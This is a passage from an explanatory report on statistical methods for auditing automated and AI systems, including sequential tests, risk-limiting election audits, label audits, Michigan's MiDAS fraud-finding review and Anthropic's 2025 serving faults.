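Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the investigator gives up. If the clinics set this limit at a score of 0.05, the risk of giving up wrongly when the true rate is 0.1% is also at most 5%. Two faults among the first 150 notes would be enough to bring the score down to the limit.

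The hoped-for rate affects how long the test takes. If the true rate is 0.5%, the clinics are well below their 1% limit, but a score designed for 0.1% will tend to shrink because each fault reduces it so much. The same is true at any rate above about 0.39%. A score designed for 0.5% loses only half its value at each fault, but it needs 595 clean notes to reach 20. The clinics can also run both scores, starting each at one half, and stop when the two add up to 20. That takes 387 clean notes and gives them a reasonable chance of passing whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.5%.

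### Why the risk stays at 5%

If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999 / 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1.

The score then stays the same on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. At higher failure rates, it falls on average. At 5%, for example, the average multiplier is 0.964.

*Ville's inequality*, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, applies to any quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. For example, a gambler might start a fair game with $1 and quit on reaching $20. No quitting rule can make a fair game profitable, so such gamblers must finish with $1 or less on average. If more than one in 20 of them reached $20, the average would be above $1.

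The guarantee is anytime-valid because it limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20. At a true rate of 1%, the clinics' score reaches 20 without any fault 3.6% of the time, after exactly one fault another 0.9% of the time, and after exactly two another 0.3%. The chances keep shrinking with each additional fault, and the total never exceeds 5%. The clinics can therefore stop when the budget runs out, or continue after reaching 20 to get stronger evidence.

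The calculation above assumes a very large population. Adjusting the multiplier for the clinics' 7,000 checkable notes reduces the number of clean notes required from 332 to 324.

### Risk-limiting audits

A *risk-limiting audit* applies this kind of test to an election. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes an audit that starts from the assumption that the announced winner did not win. Officials draw paper ballots at random until the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the highest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result. A correct result is always confirmed, though it may take a full count.

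Suppose the reported result in a two-candidate race is 56% to 44%. In a tie, each ballot would be equally likely to favor either candidate, so a ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 0.56 / 0.5 = 1.12, and a ballot for the reported loser multiplies it by 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88. If the report is right, the score takes about 420 ballots on average to reach 20. For a result of 51.1% to 48.9%, it takes about 12,400. The required sample size depends mainly on the margin and hardly at all on how many people voted.

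Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate the method with recorded results from Canada's 2019 federal election. In the district of Waterloo, their simulated audit confirmed the Liberal win after checking roughly 160 of 63,708 ballots. It compared the Liberals separately with each rival and stopped when every comparison had passed.

That audit needed no extra allowance for running several tests, because it could confirm the wrong winner only if the test against the true winner gave the wrong answer. The clinics could use the same reasoning to claim that the failure rate is below 1% at every clinic. But if they want to name the clinics that have passed so far, each clinic adds another chance of a mistake, so they would need a stricter limit for each.

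Officials can also stop sampling at any time and count every ballot without increasing the risk. An AI organization can do the same only if it still has the records, and the clinics no longer have 5,000 of their transcripts.

### Texas and Georgia in November 2026

Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, on a US Senate race decided by 12 percentage points. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) describes how officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to select ballots, which the counties then compared by hand with the reported results. If the sample doesn't give enough confidence, officials can examine more ballots, and state law allows a full hand recount if necessary.

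The dice produce a starting number for the random selection. Homan (2026), in *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, reports that 20 people in Georgia each rolled one die in public. This way, nobody can know beforehand which ballots the auditors will check, and nobody can quietly replace an awkward selection afterward. The clinics could do the same with little effort. They would first save a fixed list of the notes, then roll dice in front of someone from outside the investigation, and use the resulting number to put the whole list in random order.

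Georgia completed a much larger audit that month. It covered 20 contests with a risk limit of 5%, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Election workers hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. Some ballots counted toward more than one contest, so the workers made 1,539,171 checks, each of one ballot for one contest. The hand count matched the reported results in 99.98% of these checks, leaving roughly 300 differences.

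Georgia hand-counted so many ballots partly because it draws whole batches, averaging about 1,750 ballots, and compares each batch's hand count with its machine count. Batches are easier to retrieve than single ballots, but they usually provide less evidence per ballot. If the clinics drew whole days of notes instead of individual notes, they would have the same trade-off, and they should count each day, not each note, as one random draw.

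An election audit can find errors and still confirm the result. In Georgia's 2024 presidential audit, 381 of 442 batches matched exactly, and the other 61 had small differences, all within the expected error of a hand count (Georgia CEO, *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy*, 2024). The winner led by 115,000 votes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, so a few miscounted ballots could not have changed the outcome.

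Critics of the Texas audit objected that it covered only a fraction of the ballots. Radcliffe quotes the podcaster Joe Oltmann as saying, "A dice roll is not an audit." However, the audit must expand if the sample is inconclusive. The former CBS correspondent Lara Logan also wanted officials to verify that the people who voted were eligible. A risk-limiting audit can't do that, however many ballots it examines, because it only checks the count against the paper. Waudby-Smith and colleagues say the method requires a trustworthy paper record. Likewise, comparing the clinics' notes with transcripts would be unreliable if someone there had edited the transcripts.

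### Confidence sequences

An investigator often needs an estimate of the failure rate as well as a yes-or-no answer. A *confidence sequence* gives a new interval after every check, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance of containing the true rate only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues build the sequence by testing every possible value at once. In the clinics' case, one score would test a failure rate of 0.8%, another 0.9%, another 1%, and so on. A value drops out when its score reaches 20, and the values that remain form the interval. The true value has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping out, so the clinics can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough to be useful.

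### Financial audits with AI scores

Every ballot counts equally in an election, but monetary-unit sampling gives more weight to larger invoices. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to unequal weights. The auditor estimates what share of a company's recorded money is misstated, and stops when the confidence sequence is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points.

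The auditor draws invoices one at a time, with each remaining invoice's chance of selection proportional to its value. For every possible misstated share m, the auditor keeps a score, which the paper calls the *wealth process*:

W(new) = W(old) × (1 + λ × (Z − μ)).

Z is the misstated fraction of the invoice just drawn, multiplied by that invoice's share of the ledger and divided by its chance of selection. The division corrects for drawing some invoices more often than others. μ is the part of m that the auditor has not yet found, and λ is the size of the bet. If m is the true share, Z equals μ on average, so the game is fair and Ville's inequality applies.

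In the earlier example, the six invoices total $30,000, and invoice B is recorded at $3,000 and overstated by 20%. B makes up 10% of the ledger and has a 10% chance of being drawn first, so if the auditor draws it first, Z is 0.20. To test whether m could be as low as 5%, the auditor bets with λ = 1, and the score rises from 1 to 1 + (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.15. The $600 error is 2% of the ledger, so μ falls from 5% to 3% for the next draw, when a correct invoice would multiply the score by 0.97.

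The auditor can set some limits on the misstated share without using probability. After checking invoice B, the auditor knows that at least 2% of the ledger is misstated, and that the share can't exceed 92% even if every remaining dollar is false. Shekhar and colleagues narrow the interval to values within these limits, which helps most when a few invoices make up much of the ledger's total.

An AI system may have scored each invoice for how wrong it looks. If the auditor knows that the scores are accurate, the auditor can use them to make suspicious invoices more likely to be drawn. But scores that were accurate on last year's invoices may not be accurate on this year's, so Shekhar and colleagues offer a second method that uses the scores only to adjust the results. When the auditor draws an invoice with an unusually high score, some of the error found is due to chance in the selection,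 and the method subtracts an estimate of that part.

The better the scores have matched the errors found so far, the larger the adjustment and the faster the interval narrows. If the scores are unrelated to the errors, the adjustment shrinks toward zero and the interval is roughly what sampling alone would have given. The adjustment averages zero in either case, so bad scores can waste some effort but can't invalidate the guarantee.

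The experiments mostly used simulated ledgers, in which large transactions averaged 10 to 1,000 times the size of small ones. Over 500 runs, drawing transactions by value took far fewer checks than drawing them all with equal chance. Without the limits known with certainty, equal-chance sampling had to check the entire ledger to narrow the estimate to a range 5 percentage points wide. Selecting by AI score further reduced the number of checks when every score was within 10% of the true error. When the scores' accuracy was unknown, the adjustment saved many checks if the scores closely tracked the errors and few if they didn't.

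Real scores are likely to be messier than the simulated ones, each of which was a single number made by mixing the true error with random noise. An AI system's mistakes may instead be concentrated in one type of transaction. The auditing firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped fund the research, but the main uncertainty is how well the methods work on real records.

### Auditing labels by priority

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) tested the financial method on real data and found a faster alternative, ATLAS. Their main example comes from conservation projects in Kenya, where landowners can be paid according to the variety of wildlife recorded. The 33,403 species labels in the data gave a diversity score of 8.16 as submitted, but only 4.94 after experts corrected them.

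Some mistakes affect that score far more than others. Labeling a cow as a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common antelopes may change almost nothing. ATLAS groups the records by submitted label and camera station, then uses the checks so far to predict how uncertain each group is and how much its corrections could change the result. It draws more records from groups that are large and uncertain. Every record still has some chance of selection, and ATLAS corrects the estimate for the unequal chances, so poor predictions slow the audit but don't invalidate it.

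The table gives the median number of checks needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, at 95.5% confidence. CIFAR-10N and ReImageNet contain image labels, and CleanCoNLL contains labels for names in text.

| Method | Kenya | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, by priority | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS, at random | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
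| Shekhar and colleagues, scores used to adjust | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Older confidence sequence | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |
| Fixed sample, approximate formula | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |

On the Kenyan data, choosing records by priority saved about a quarter of the checks. Using the predictions better in the calculation saved more, since even the version of ATLAS that chose records at random needed far fewer checks than the older methods. On CleanCoNLL, priority made little difference. The financial method had a lower median number of checks there, but a quarter of its runs failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks.

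The Kenyan data also show the danger of trusting scores too much. When Lin and colleagues used the version of the financial method that selects directly by predicted error, more than three-quarters of the runs were still unfinished after 5,000 checks. Shekhar and colleagues had recommended that version only when the accuracy of the scores is known.

For the diversity score, Lin and colleagues also tried a statistical model without an anytime-valid guarantee. It needed a median of only 250 checks, and its interval contained the true score at the stopping point in 96 of 100 runs. But the interval contained the true score at every look along the way in only 71 runs. Someone who stopped at a convenient moment instead of following the planned rule could therefore have been wrong in as many as 29 runs, rather than 4.

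ATLAS gains little when errors are spread evenly across groups. It also treats the expert's label as the truth, so its interval doesn't account for experts' mistakes. The experiments only replayed audits on records that experts had already corrected.

### Deciding whether an update made things worse

The clinics may also want to know whether the June update changed the scribe's accuracy. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, address that question with a method called SOLD, which uses a fixed set of prompts that both versions of a model have answered. A prompt scores 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old version is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. The developer decides in advance how small a change must be to count as negligible.

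An AI judge first estimates the probability of each outcome for every prompt. People then label prompts one at a time, and SOLD uses their labels to correct the judge's estimate. SOLD stops when it can conclude that the update improved accuracy, reduced it or made a negligible difference. It runs four tests at once, and in any given situation up to two of them could produce a wrong decision. Each test therefore must reach a score of 40 instead of 20 to keep the total risk at 5%.

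To save labels, people can concentrate on the prompts where the judge is unsure. This works well for a sample of fixed size but can fail badly in a sequential test. Suppose the judge assigns a 99% probability that only the new version is right, so the prompt has a tiny chance of selection. If a person did label it and found that only the old version was right, the correction for its low chance of selection would give that one label enormous weight. The test has to keep all its bets small in case this happens, so the evidence builds slowly even if it never does. SOLD avoids this by labeling prompts where the judge is confident more often when the judge could be wrong by a large amount.

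In the hardest simulated case, with 3,000 prompts, concentrating on uncertain prompts needed more labels when the judge was more accurate, rising from 1,426 at 93.3% accuracy to 2,743 at 99.9%. SOLD needed 518 labels with the 99.9% accurate judge.

Zhou and colleagues also replayed real updates whose outcomes were already known. On EVOUNA, a collection of questions with human-checked answers, choosing prompts at random without a judge required 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD on average. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge, choosing at random without a judge required 5.41 times as many. None of the methods made a wrong decision in these replays.

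The savings depend on the judge's stated confidence as well as its accuracy. In simulations with a severely overconfident judge, SOLD needed nearly twice as many labels unless it recalibrated the judge's probabilities along the way. The savings are small when the change in accuracy is close to the limit. On EVOUNA, where some updates improved accuracy by only slightly more than the limit, labeling every prompt on which the two versions differed would have taken just 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD.

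To use SOLD, the clinics would need the vendor to run both versions of the scribe on the same transcripts. This could help show whether the update introduced the fault, but the clinics would still have to check the original notes to find the affected patients.

### What flexible stopping costs

An anytime-valid interval is usually wider than an ordinary one from the same data. After 299 clean notes, the ordinary upper bound is 1.0%, while a confidence sequence based on Wald's test against 0.1% gives 1.1%. If one of the 299 notes is faulty, the bounds are 1.6% and 2.1%. The anytime-valid interval is wider because it has to remain valid whenever the investigator stops checking. An investigator who is certain to check exactly 299 notes doesn't need that flexibility and can use the ordinary interval.

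The comparison is harder to make from the table of label audits because the methods differ in more than their stopping rules. ATLAS needed fewer checks than the fixed sample on the Kenyan data because it used predictions that the fixed sample ignored, but it needed about twice as many on ReImageNet and CleanCoNLL. The fixed-sample figures are also somewhat optimistic because they rely on an approximation and on knowing in advance how much the labels vary.

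Flexible stopping also requires strict control over which output the reviewer checks next. She may stop whenever she likes, but she can't skip a note because it looks tedious or add notes from a doctor she has begun to suspect. She can check that doctor's notes in a separate targeted search, as long as she doesn't include the results in the score.

Delays can break the random order. Suppose the clinics send 600 randomly chosen notes to ten reviewers and update the score as the answers come back. Short, simple notes will probably come back first, and if the scribe invents examinations mainly in long consultations, the score could reach 20 before the difficult notes arrive. The clinics should enter the results in the order of the original draw, even if that means waiting for a slow reviewer.

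## Michigan's automated fraud findings: a review that widened group by group

If reviewers check outputs in random order, they can estimate the failure rate for the whole list wherever they stop. When Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed its automated fraud findings in 2016 and 2017, it instead checked one kind of case first, and for months the review's only published error rate came from that group. The agency eventually checked every case on its list, so its final figures show how wrong a forecast from the first group would have been.

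### How the system found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It applied programmed rules, called logic trees, that the agency had written, and was not a learned model. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by five claimants, describes the steps MiDAS followed.

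MiDAS compared claimants' records with what employers had reported. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 on paper. If she missed the deadline, the rules led to a finding of deliberate fraud. If she answered, some multiple-choice options led to the same finding even when she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. A claimant who neither appealed within 30 days nor paid could lose her tax refunds and part of her wages.

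Under another rule, if the agency had only an employer's total for a quarter, it spread the wages evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked in April and claimed benefits in June would appear to have earned wages in June. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, pointed out that her notice listed wages of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June.

Fixed rules give the same answer for the same inputs, so a bad rule affects every case that meets its conditions. An investigator can list those cases from the records, which isn't possible when an AI scribe invents an examination in 4% of its notes. The list has to go by the date of the finding, not the date the benefits were paid. The Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017) reports that MiDAS looked back six years, so some of MiDAS's findings concerned benefits paid as early as 2007.

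### Who noticed, and who pressed for a review

Suspected fraud rose fivefold soon after MiDAS started. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) describes how lawyers for the unemployed noticed a surge in appeals and found that judges kept throwing out the accusations. The agency took the rise in suspected fraud as a sign that the system was catching fraud that had previously gone undetected.

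In February 2016, the state's Auditor General reported that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed (FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016)). This figure was a strong warning but a poor estimate of the overall error rate, because the people who appealed knew about the accusation and thought they could win. The 92% not upheld also included cases that judges had sent back to the agency for another look without overturning them.

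Most people never appealed. The agency later counted 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed and 4,955 resolved through appeals, or about 7% of the total. A lawyer quoted in Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016) said the agency had sent many of the notices to online accounts that people had no reason to check once their benefits ended.

Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, asked the governor in spring 2016 to review every fraud finding made since the system was automated. The state replied that its law barred it from reopening cases more than a year old (Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016)). The US Labor Department disagreed because Michigan had not followed federal rules when it decided those cases, and the state risked losing $100 million in federal funding if it refused to reopen them. An agency spokesman still said that "there's nothing wrong with the system" and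 blamed inaccurate information from employers (WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016)). Even if he was right about the cause, the findings were wrong and had to be corrected for the people accused.

### The review, group by group

The agency first reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. It overturned 20,965 (93.5%) and upheld 1,462, the Associated Press (2017) reported in January. Levin called for a review of the remaining cases, and the agency agreed.

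The next group was about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified and staff had also worked on. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final tally in August. Of 62,784 cases, the computer had decided 40,195 alone, and the agency reversed 85% of those. The computer had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports 43,928 reversals in total, or 70% of the cases.

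### Why the totals differ

| Published | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Nearly 30,000 | People flagged in 2014 and 2015 |
| May 2016 | About 60,000 | All alleged fraud cases, according to Levin |
| January 2017 | About 53,600 | Fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 |
| February and May 2017 | About 50,000 | Cases under review, involving about 40,000 people |
| August 2017 | 62,784 | Cases reviewed, involving 49,910 people |
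| August 2017 | 4,955 | Further cases already resolved through appeals |

Some of these differences come only from units or dates. For example, the first row covers a shorter period, and one person could have several cases. Charette writes that more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused, but that number matches 85% of the 40,195 computer-only *cases* and leaves out cases with staff involvement.

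The growth from about 50,000 cases to 62,784 is a bigger problem, and the August announcement doesn't explain it. The computer-only group grew by nearly 18,000 cases while the other group shrank by more than 5,000, so the agency probably moved some cases into the computer-only group.

The court ruling shows how that could happen. An employee opened the fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, but the decisions are marked "batch", which indicates an automatic step. MiDAS made them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., yet an agency witness testified that an examiner had decided her cases. Even when employees did make the decision, they could be applying the same logic trees. The clinics would have a similar problem if they separated the notes that doctors had checked from those they hadn't, because a doctor could be logged as opening a note she never read.

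The end date has a similar weakness. The review stopped at August 2015, when the agency turned off automatic decisions. But John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, which represented claimants, told Michigan Public in May 2016 that he had since seen dozens of hearings at which the employee who had signed the finding could not give a basis for it. If the rules caused the errors, some later findings belonged in the review as well.

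### What a reversal meant

The agency's May announcement gives its reasons for the 6,872 reversals in the second group.

| Reason | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A judge had returned the case | 0.5% |

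The Labor Department had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed those findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures. A reversal for that reason means the evidence didn't support a finding of fraud, but it doesn't show whether the person had been overpaid.

In August, the agency said that in most reversals people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. That is hard to confirm for the averaging cases because the weekly wages were often missing. The failure rate for these cases is 47.5% if every unsupported fraud finding counts as a failure, but about 2.4% if only those reversed because there was no overpayment count. The broader definition suits this review better because the penalties were for fraud.

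### What the first group would have predicted

Applying the first group's error rate to every case in the final count would have predicted

62,784 × 0.935 ≈ 58,700 reversals.

The agency found 43,928, so the forecast is about a third too high. Most of the excess, roughly 11,200 cases, comes from assuming that the cases with staff involvement were as bad as the computer-only ones.

Another 3,400 or so comes from the computer-only group. If the 22,427 cases reviewed first all stayed in that group and kept their results, the agency reversed only about 74% of the computer-only cases it reviewed later. The agency had not chosen the first batch at random, so its reversal rate was a poor estimate even for other computer-only cases.

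In January 2017, an official would have used the count of 53,600 cases and predicted about 50,100 reversals. That forecast is closer to the true total, but only because the count was too low and the rate too high, so the errors partly offset each other. By May, the official could have used a better method, applying a separate rate to each group and adding 47.5% of 28,000 to the 20,965 reversals already made. The result, about 34,300, is 9,600 too low because the agency had not yet counted all the cases or settled which group they belonged to.

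### What 800 cases could have shown

The agency could have had a good estimate much earlier by *stratifying*, which means dividing the population into parts, called strata, and sampling each one separately. Here the natural strata are the cases the computer decided alone and the cases that staff also handled. If N is the number of cases in a stratum and p the share reversed in its sample, the estimated total is

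N₁ × p₁ + N₂ × p₂.

For a random sample of n cases, the 95% margin of error on a stratum's total is about 1.96 × N × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is widest when p is 50%, so an investigator who doesn't know the rate can assume 50% when planning the sample. Estimating a rate of 50% to within 5 percentage points takes 385 cases. The table assumes 400 cases from each stratum and uses the rates the agency eventually found.

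| Stratum | Cases | Sample | Expected reversals in sample | Estimated total reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 400 | 340 | 34,200 ± 1,400 |
| Staff involved | 22,589 | 400 | 176 | 9,900 ± 1,100 |
| Both | 62,784 | 800 | 516 | 44,100 ± 1,800 |

The combined margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. It is smaller than the sum of the two margins because sampling errors in separate strata partly cancel.

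A simple random sample of 800 from the whole list would have estimated the total nearly as well, with a margin of about 2,000. The main benefit of stratifying here is a reliable rate for each group. Even 50 cases from each group would probably have shown that the rates were very different, since the margin on the difference would have been about 17 points and the actual difference was 41.

The agency had reviewed about 7,000 of the staff-involved cases by early January 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), and 14,454 by early May. At that pace, about 64 cases a day, reviewing a sample of 800 would have taken less than two weeks. If the agency had drawn the sample when Levin asked for a review, it could have had both rates about a year before it published the first result for the second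 group. But it would first have needed a complete list of cases, since thousands were missing from the early counts.

The rates wouldn't show how much the staff helped, because the cases MiDAS referred to investigators may have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start than those it decided automatically.

### Why every case still needed a check

A sample of 800 would have identified about 516 wrong findings and left about 43,400 in place. A Medicare provider can repay a projected total, but Michigan had accused particular people and had to clear the wrongly accused by name, so the agency owed them a review of every finding.

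The sample would have given the agency strong grounds to stop collecting on all the findings during the review, since roughly 70% of them were likely to be wrong. Stopping would have delayed the recovery of money from people whose findings the agency later upheld. Instead, a general halt came with a federal court settlement in February 2017, nine months after the dispute over Levin's request became public. Starting the full review with the computer-only cases made sense, because each hundred checked would clear about 85 findings instead of 44, but checking those cases couldn't give an error rate for the rest.

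A census can also miss errors. Michelle Davison, one of the five plaintiffs, won an appeal in May 2017 after the agency had reviewed her case, which suggests the review had left the finding in place. The agency also had trouble reaching people, as the blood services did. A new decision it mailed to Mendyk in October 2016 came back as undeliverable.

The delay harmed the people accused. Theresa Martin was paid every two weeks and reported half of each paycheck as her weekly income, which didn't match her employer's weekly figures. According to Northern Express, the state demanded $9,000 from her over $2,000 in benefits, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name. More than 1,000 people filed for bankruptcy (Gorchow, 2021, *Federal Windfall Not Jumpstarting Settlement Talks In Unemployment Case*). WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* reports that the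 state did not drop criminal charges against 186 people until July 2017. The agency's refunds totaled $20.8 million, but House Democrats objected that this left out families' court costs and late fees.

A separate class action sought compensation for the harm. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) confirmed that claimants could sue the state for damages, but an earlier ruling had required them to act within six months of the first seizure of their property. That limited the case to people who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. By then, only 8,205 people were eligible, of whom 3,206 had filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

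## Anthropic's three serving faults of 2025: scope by cause, platform and user

Michigan could correct its totals because each fraud finding was a separate case against a named person, and staff could review them all. Anthropic couldn't review every case in 2025, when users complained for weeks that its AI model Claude was giving worse answers, because it serves millions of users and restricts who may read their conversations. The complaints also turned out to have three separate causes. The percentages Anthropic eventually published measure how many requests went to the wrong servers, not how many answers were wrong.

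### Three faults behind one set of complaints

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the complaints began in early August and at first looked like normal variation in user feedback. Such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, as the software developer Simon Willison observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. By late August, the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation.

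The *routing fault* began on August 5. Anthropic was preparing servers for conversations of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Some shorter requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests there.

The *corruption fault* came from a wrong setting that Anthropic applied on August 25 to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

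The *selection fault* affected how the software chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these candidates faster. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results and drop the most likely token.

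| Fault | Model | Period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix began September 4 | Confirmed |
| Corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25–28 | Confirmed |
| Corruption | Sonnet 4 | August 25–September 2 | Confirmed |
| Selection | Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26–September 4 | Confirmed |
| Selection | Opus 3 | Until September 12 | User reports fit the fault |
| Selection | Sonnet 4 | End date not given | Never reproduced |

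A request to Sonnet 4 on August 10 was therefore exposed only to the routing fault. By August 30, such a request was exposed to two faults and possibly all three, unless it came through another company's cloud, where only the routing fault occurred.

The compiler bug predated the period in the table. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token and added a workaround, which unintentionally hid the deeper bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in the August rewrite because it believed it had fixed the cause. The affected period starts with that removal, but investigators also need to check the months before the workaround was added, because the bug may have affected output then too.

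### What each percentage is a share of

All the published percentages concern the routing fault.

| Figure | Share of what | When |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Sonnet 4 requests | Initially, from August 5 |
| 16% | Sonnet 4 requests | Worst hour, on August 31 |
| About 30% | Claude Code users with at least one misrouted message | Whole episode |
| 0.18% | Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock | Peak, from August 12 |
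| Under 0.0004% | Requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI | August 27–September 16 |

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, and Bedrock and Vertex AI are cloud services through which other companies use Claude. The peak share of misrouted requests was nearly 90 times as high in Anthropic's headline figure as on Bedrock, and on Vertex AI fewer than four requests in a million were misrouted. An average across platforms would have overstated the problem for Vertex AI customers and understated it for Anthropic's own.

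The 16% is the rate for a single hour, so multiplying it by a month of traffic would greatly overstate the total, while using 0.8% would understate it. Suppose traffic was steady and the rate stayed at 0.8% for the 24 days before August 29, then averaged 8% (an invented figure) for six days. The overall rate would be about 2.2%, and those six days would account for 71% of the misrouted requests. An investigator therefore needs the rate for each day or hour, weighted by traffic.

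The share of requests misrouted also measures exposure, like the share of Waymo's cars that had the defective software. Some misrouted requests may still have received a good answer. Anthropic gave no failure rate for these requests, and no percentages for the corruption and selection faults. That may be because a server log can record where a request went, while finding a stray Thai word requires examining the answer.

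### How the scope changed between notices

Anthropic's first notice, which Willison quotes, gave dates only for Opus 4.1, which had a problem for 56.5 hours from August 25 to August 28. It said the same problem had also affected Opus 4, where a rollback was still under way. The dates and models suggest this was the corruption fault. According to the postmortem, that fault continued in Sonnet 4 until September 2, five days after it ended in the Opus models. Checking every model that had received the same change might have caught the fault in Sonnet 4 sooner.

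Ranganathan and colleagues found that about 96% of Microsoft's high-severity incidents affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model. But most of those incidents produced error codes, and an organization can contain a failure much faster when it can see it. A silent fault in shared software can affect every model that uses it.

Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved issues on September 9. One had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with a greater impact from August 29. The other had affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5. On September 12, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the second issue.

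"A small percentage" was fair for the first weeks, but few readers would have guessed that it included an hour at 16% or nearly a third of Claude Code users. The September 4 end date was also too simple, because Anthropic only began deploying the routing fix that day. It finished the rollout to its own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16, but the Bedrock rollout was still under way when the postmortem appeared. A Bedrock customer who looked for affected answers only up to September 4 would have stopped too early.

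### From requests to users

The share of users can far exceed the share of requests because each user sends many requests. If every request independently has a probability p of going to the wrong server, the chance that a user who sends n requests has at least one misrouted is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a user who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In the worst hour, when the rate was 16%, a user who sent two requests had a 29% chance.

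This calculation shows that 0.8% and 30% are compatible, but it doesn't explain why the share was 30%. Programmers can easily send hundreds of requests in a month, and if each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 500 would have a 98% chance of at least one misrouted request. The published share is lower partly because some users sent few requests or, presumably, used other models, and partly because the requests were not independent.

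Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. The table shows the effect on 1,000 hypothetical users who send 45 requests each, with 0.8% of all requests misrouted and routing assumed to be completely sticky within a session.

| Pattern of use | Misrouted requests | Users affected | Misrouted requests per affected user |
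|---|---|---|---|
| Every request routed separately | 360 | 303 | 1.2 |
| Nine sessions of five requests | 360 | 70 | 5.2 |
| One session of 45 requests | 360 | 8 | 45 |

The same 0.8% can mean that 303 people have a minor problem or that eight people find the product useless. This difference in how faults are spread across users also helps explain why the complaints seemed contradictory, since one user could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague with the same model noticed nothing. An organization needs the number of affected users when deciding whom to notify, but it also needs the number of faulty outputs per user to judge how badly they were affected.

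### Clustered samples and the design effect

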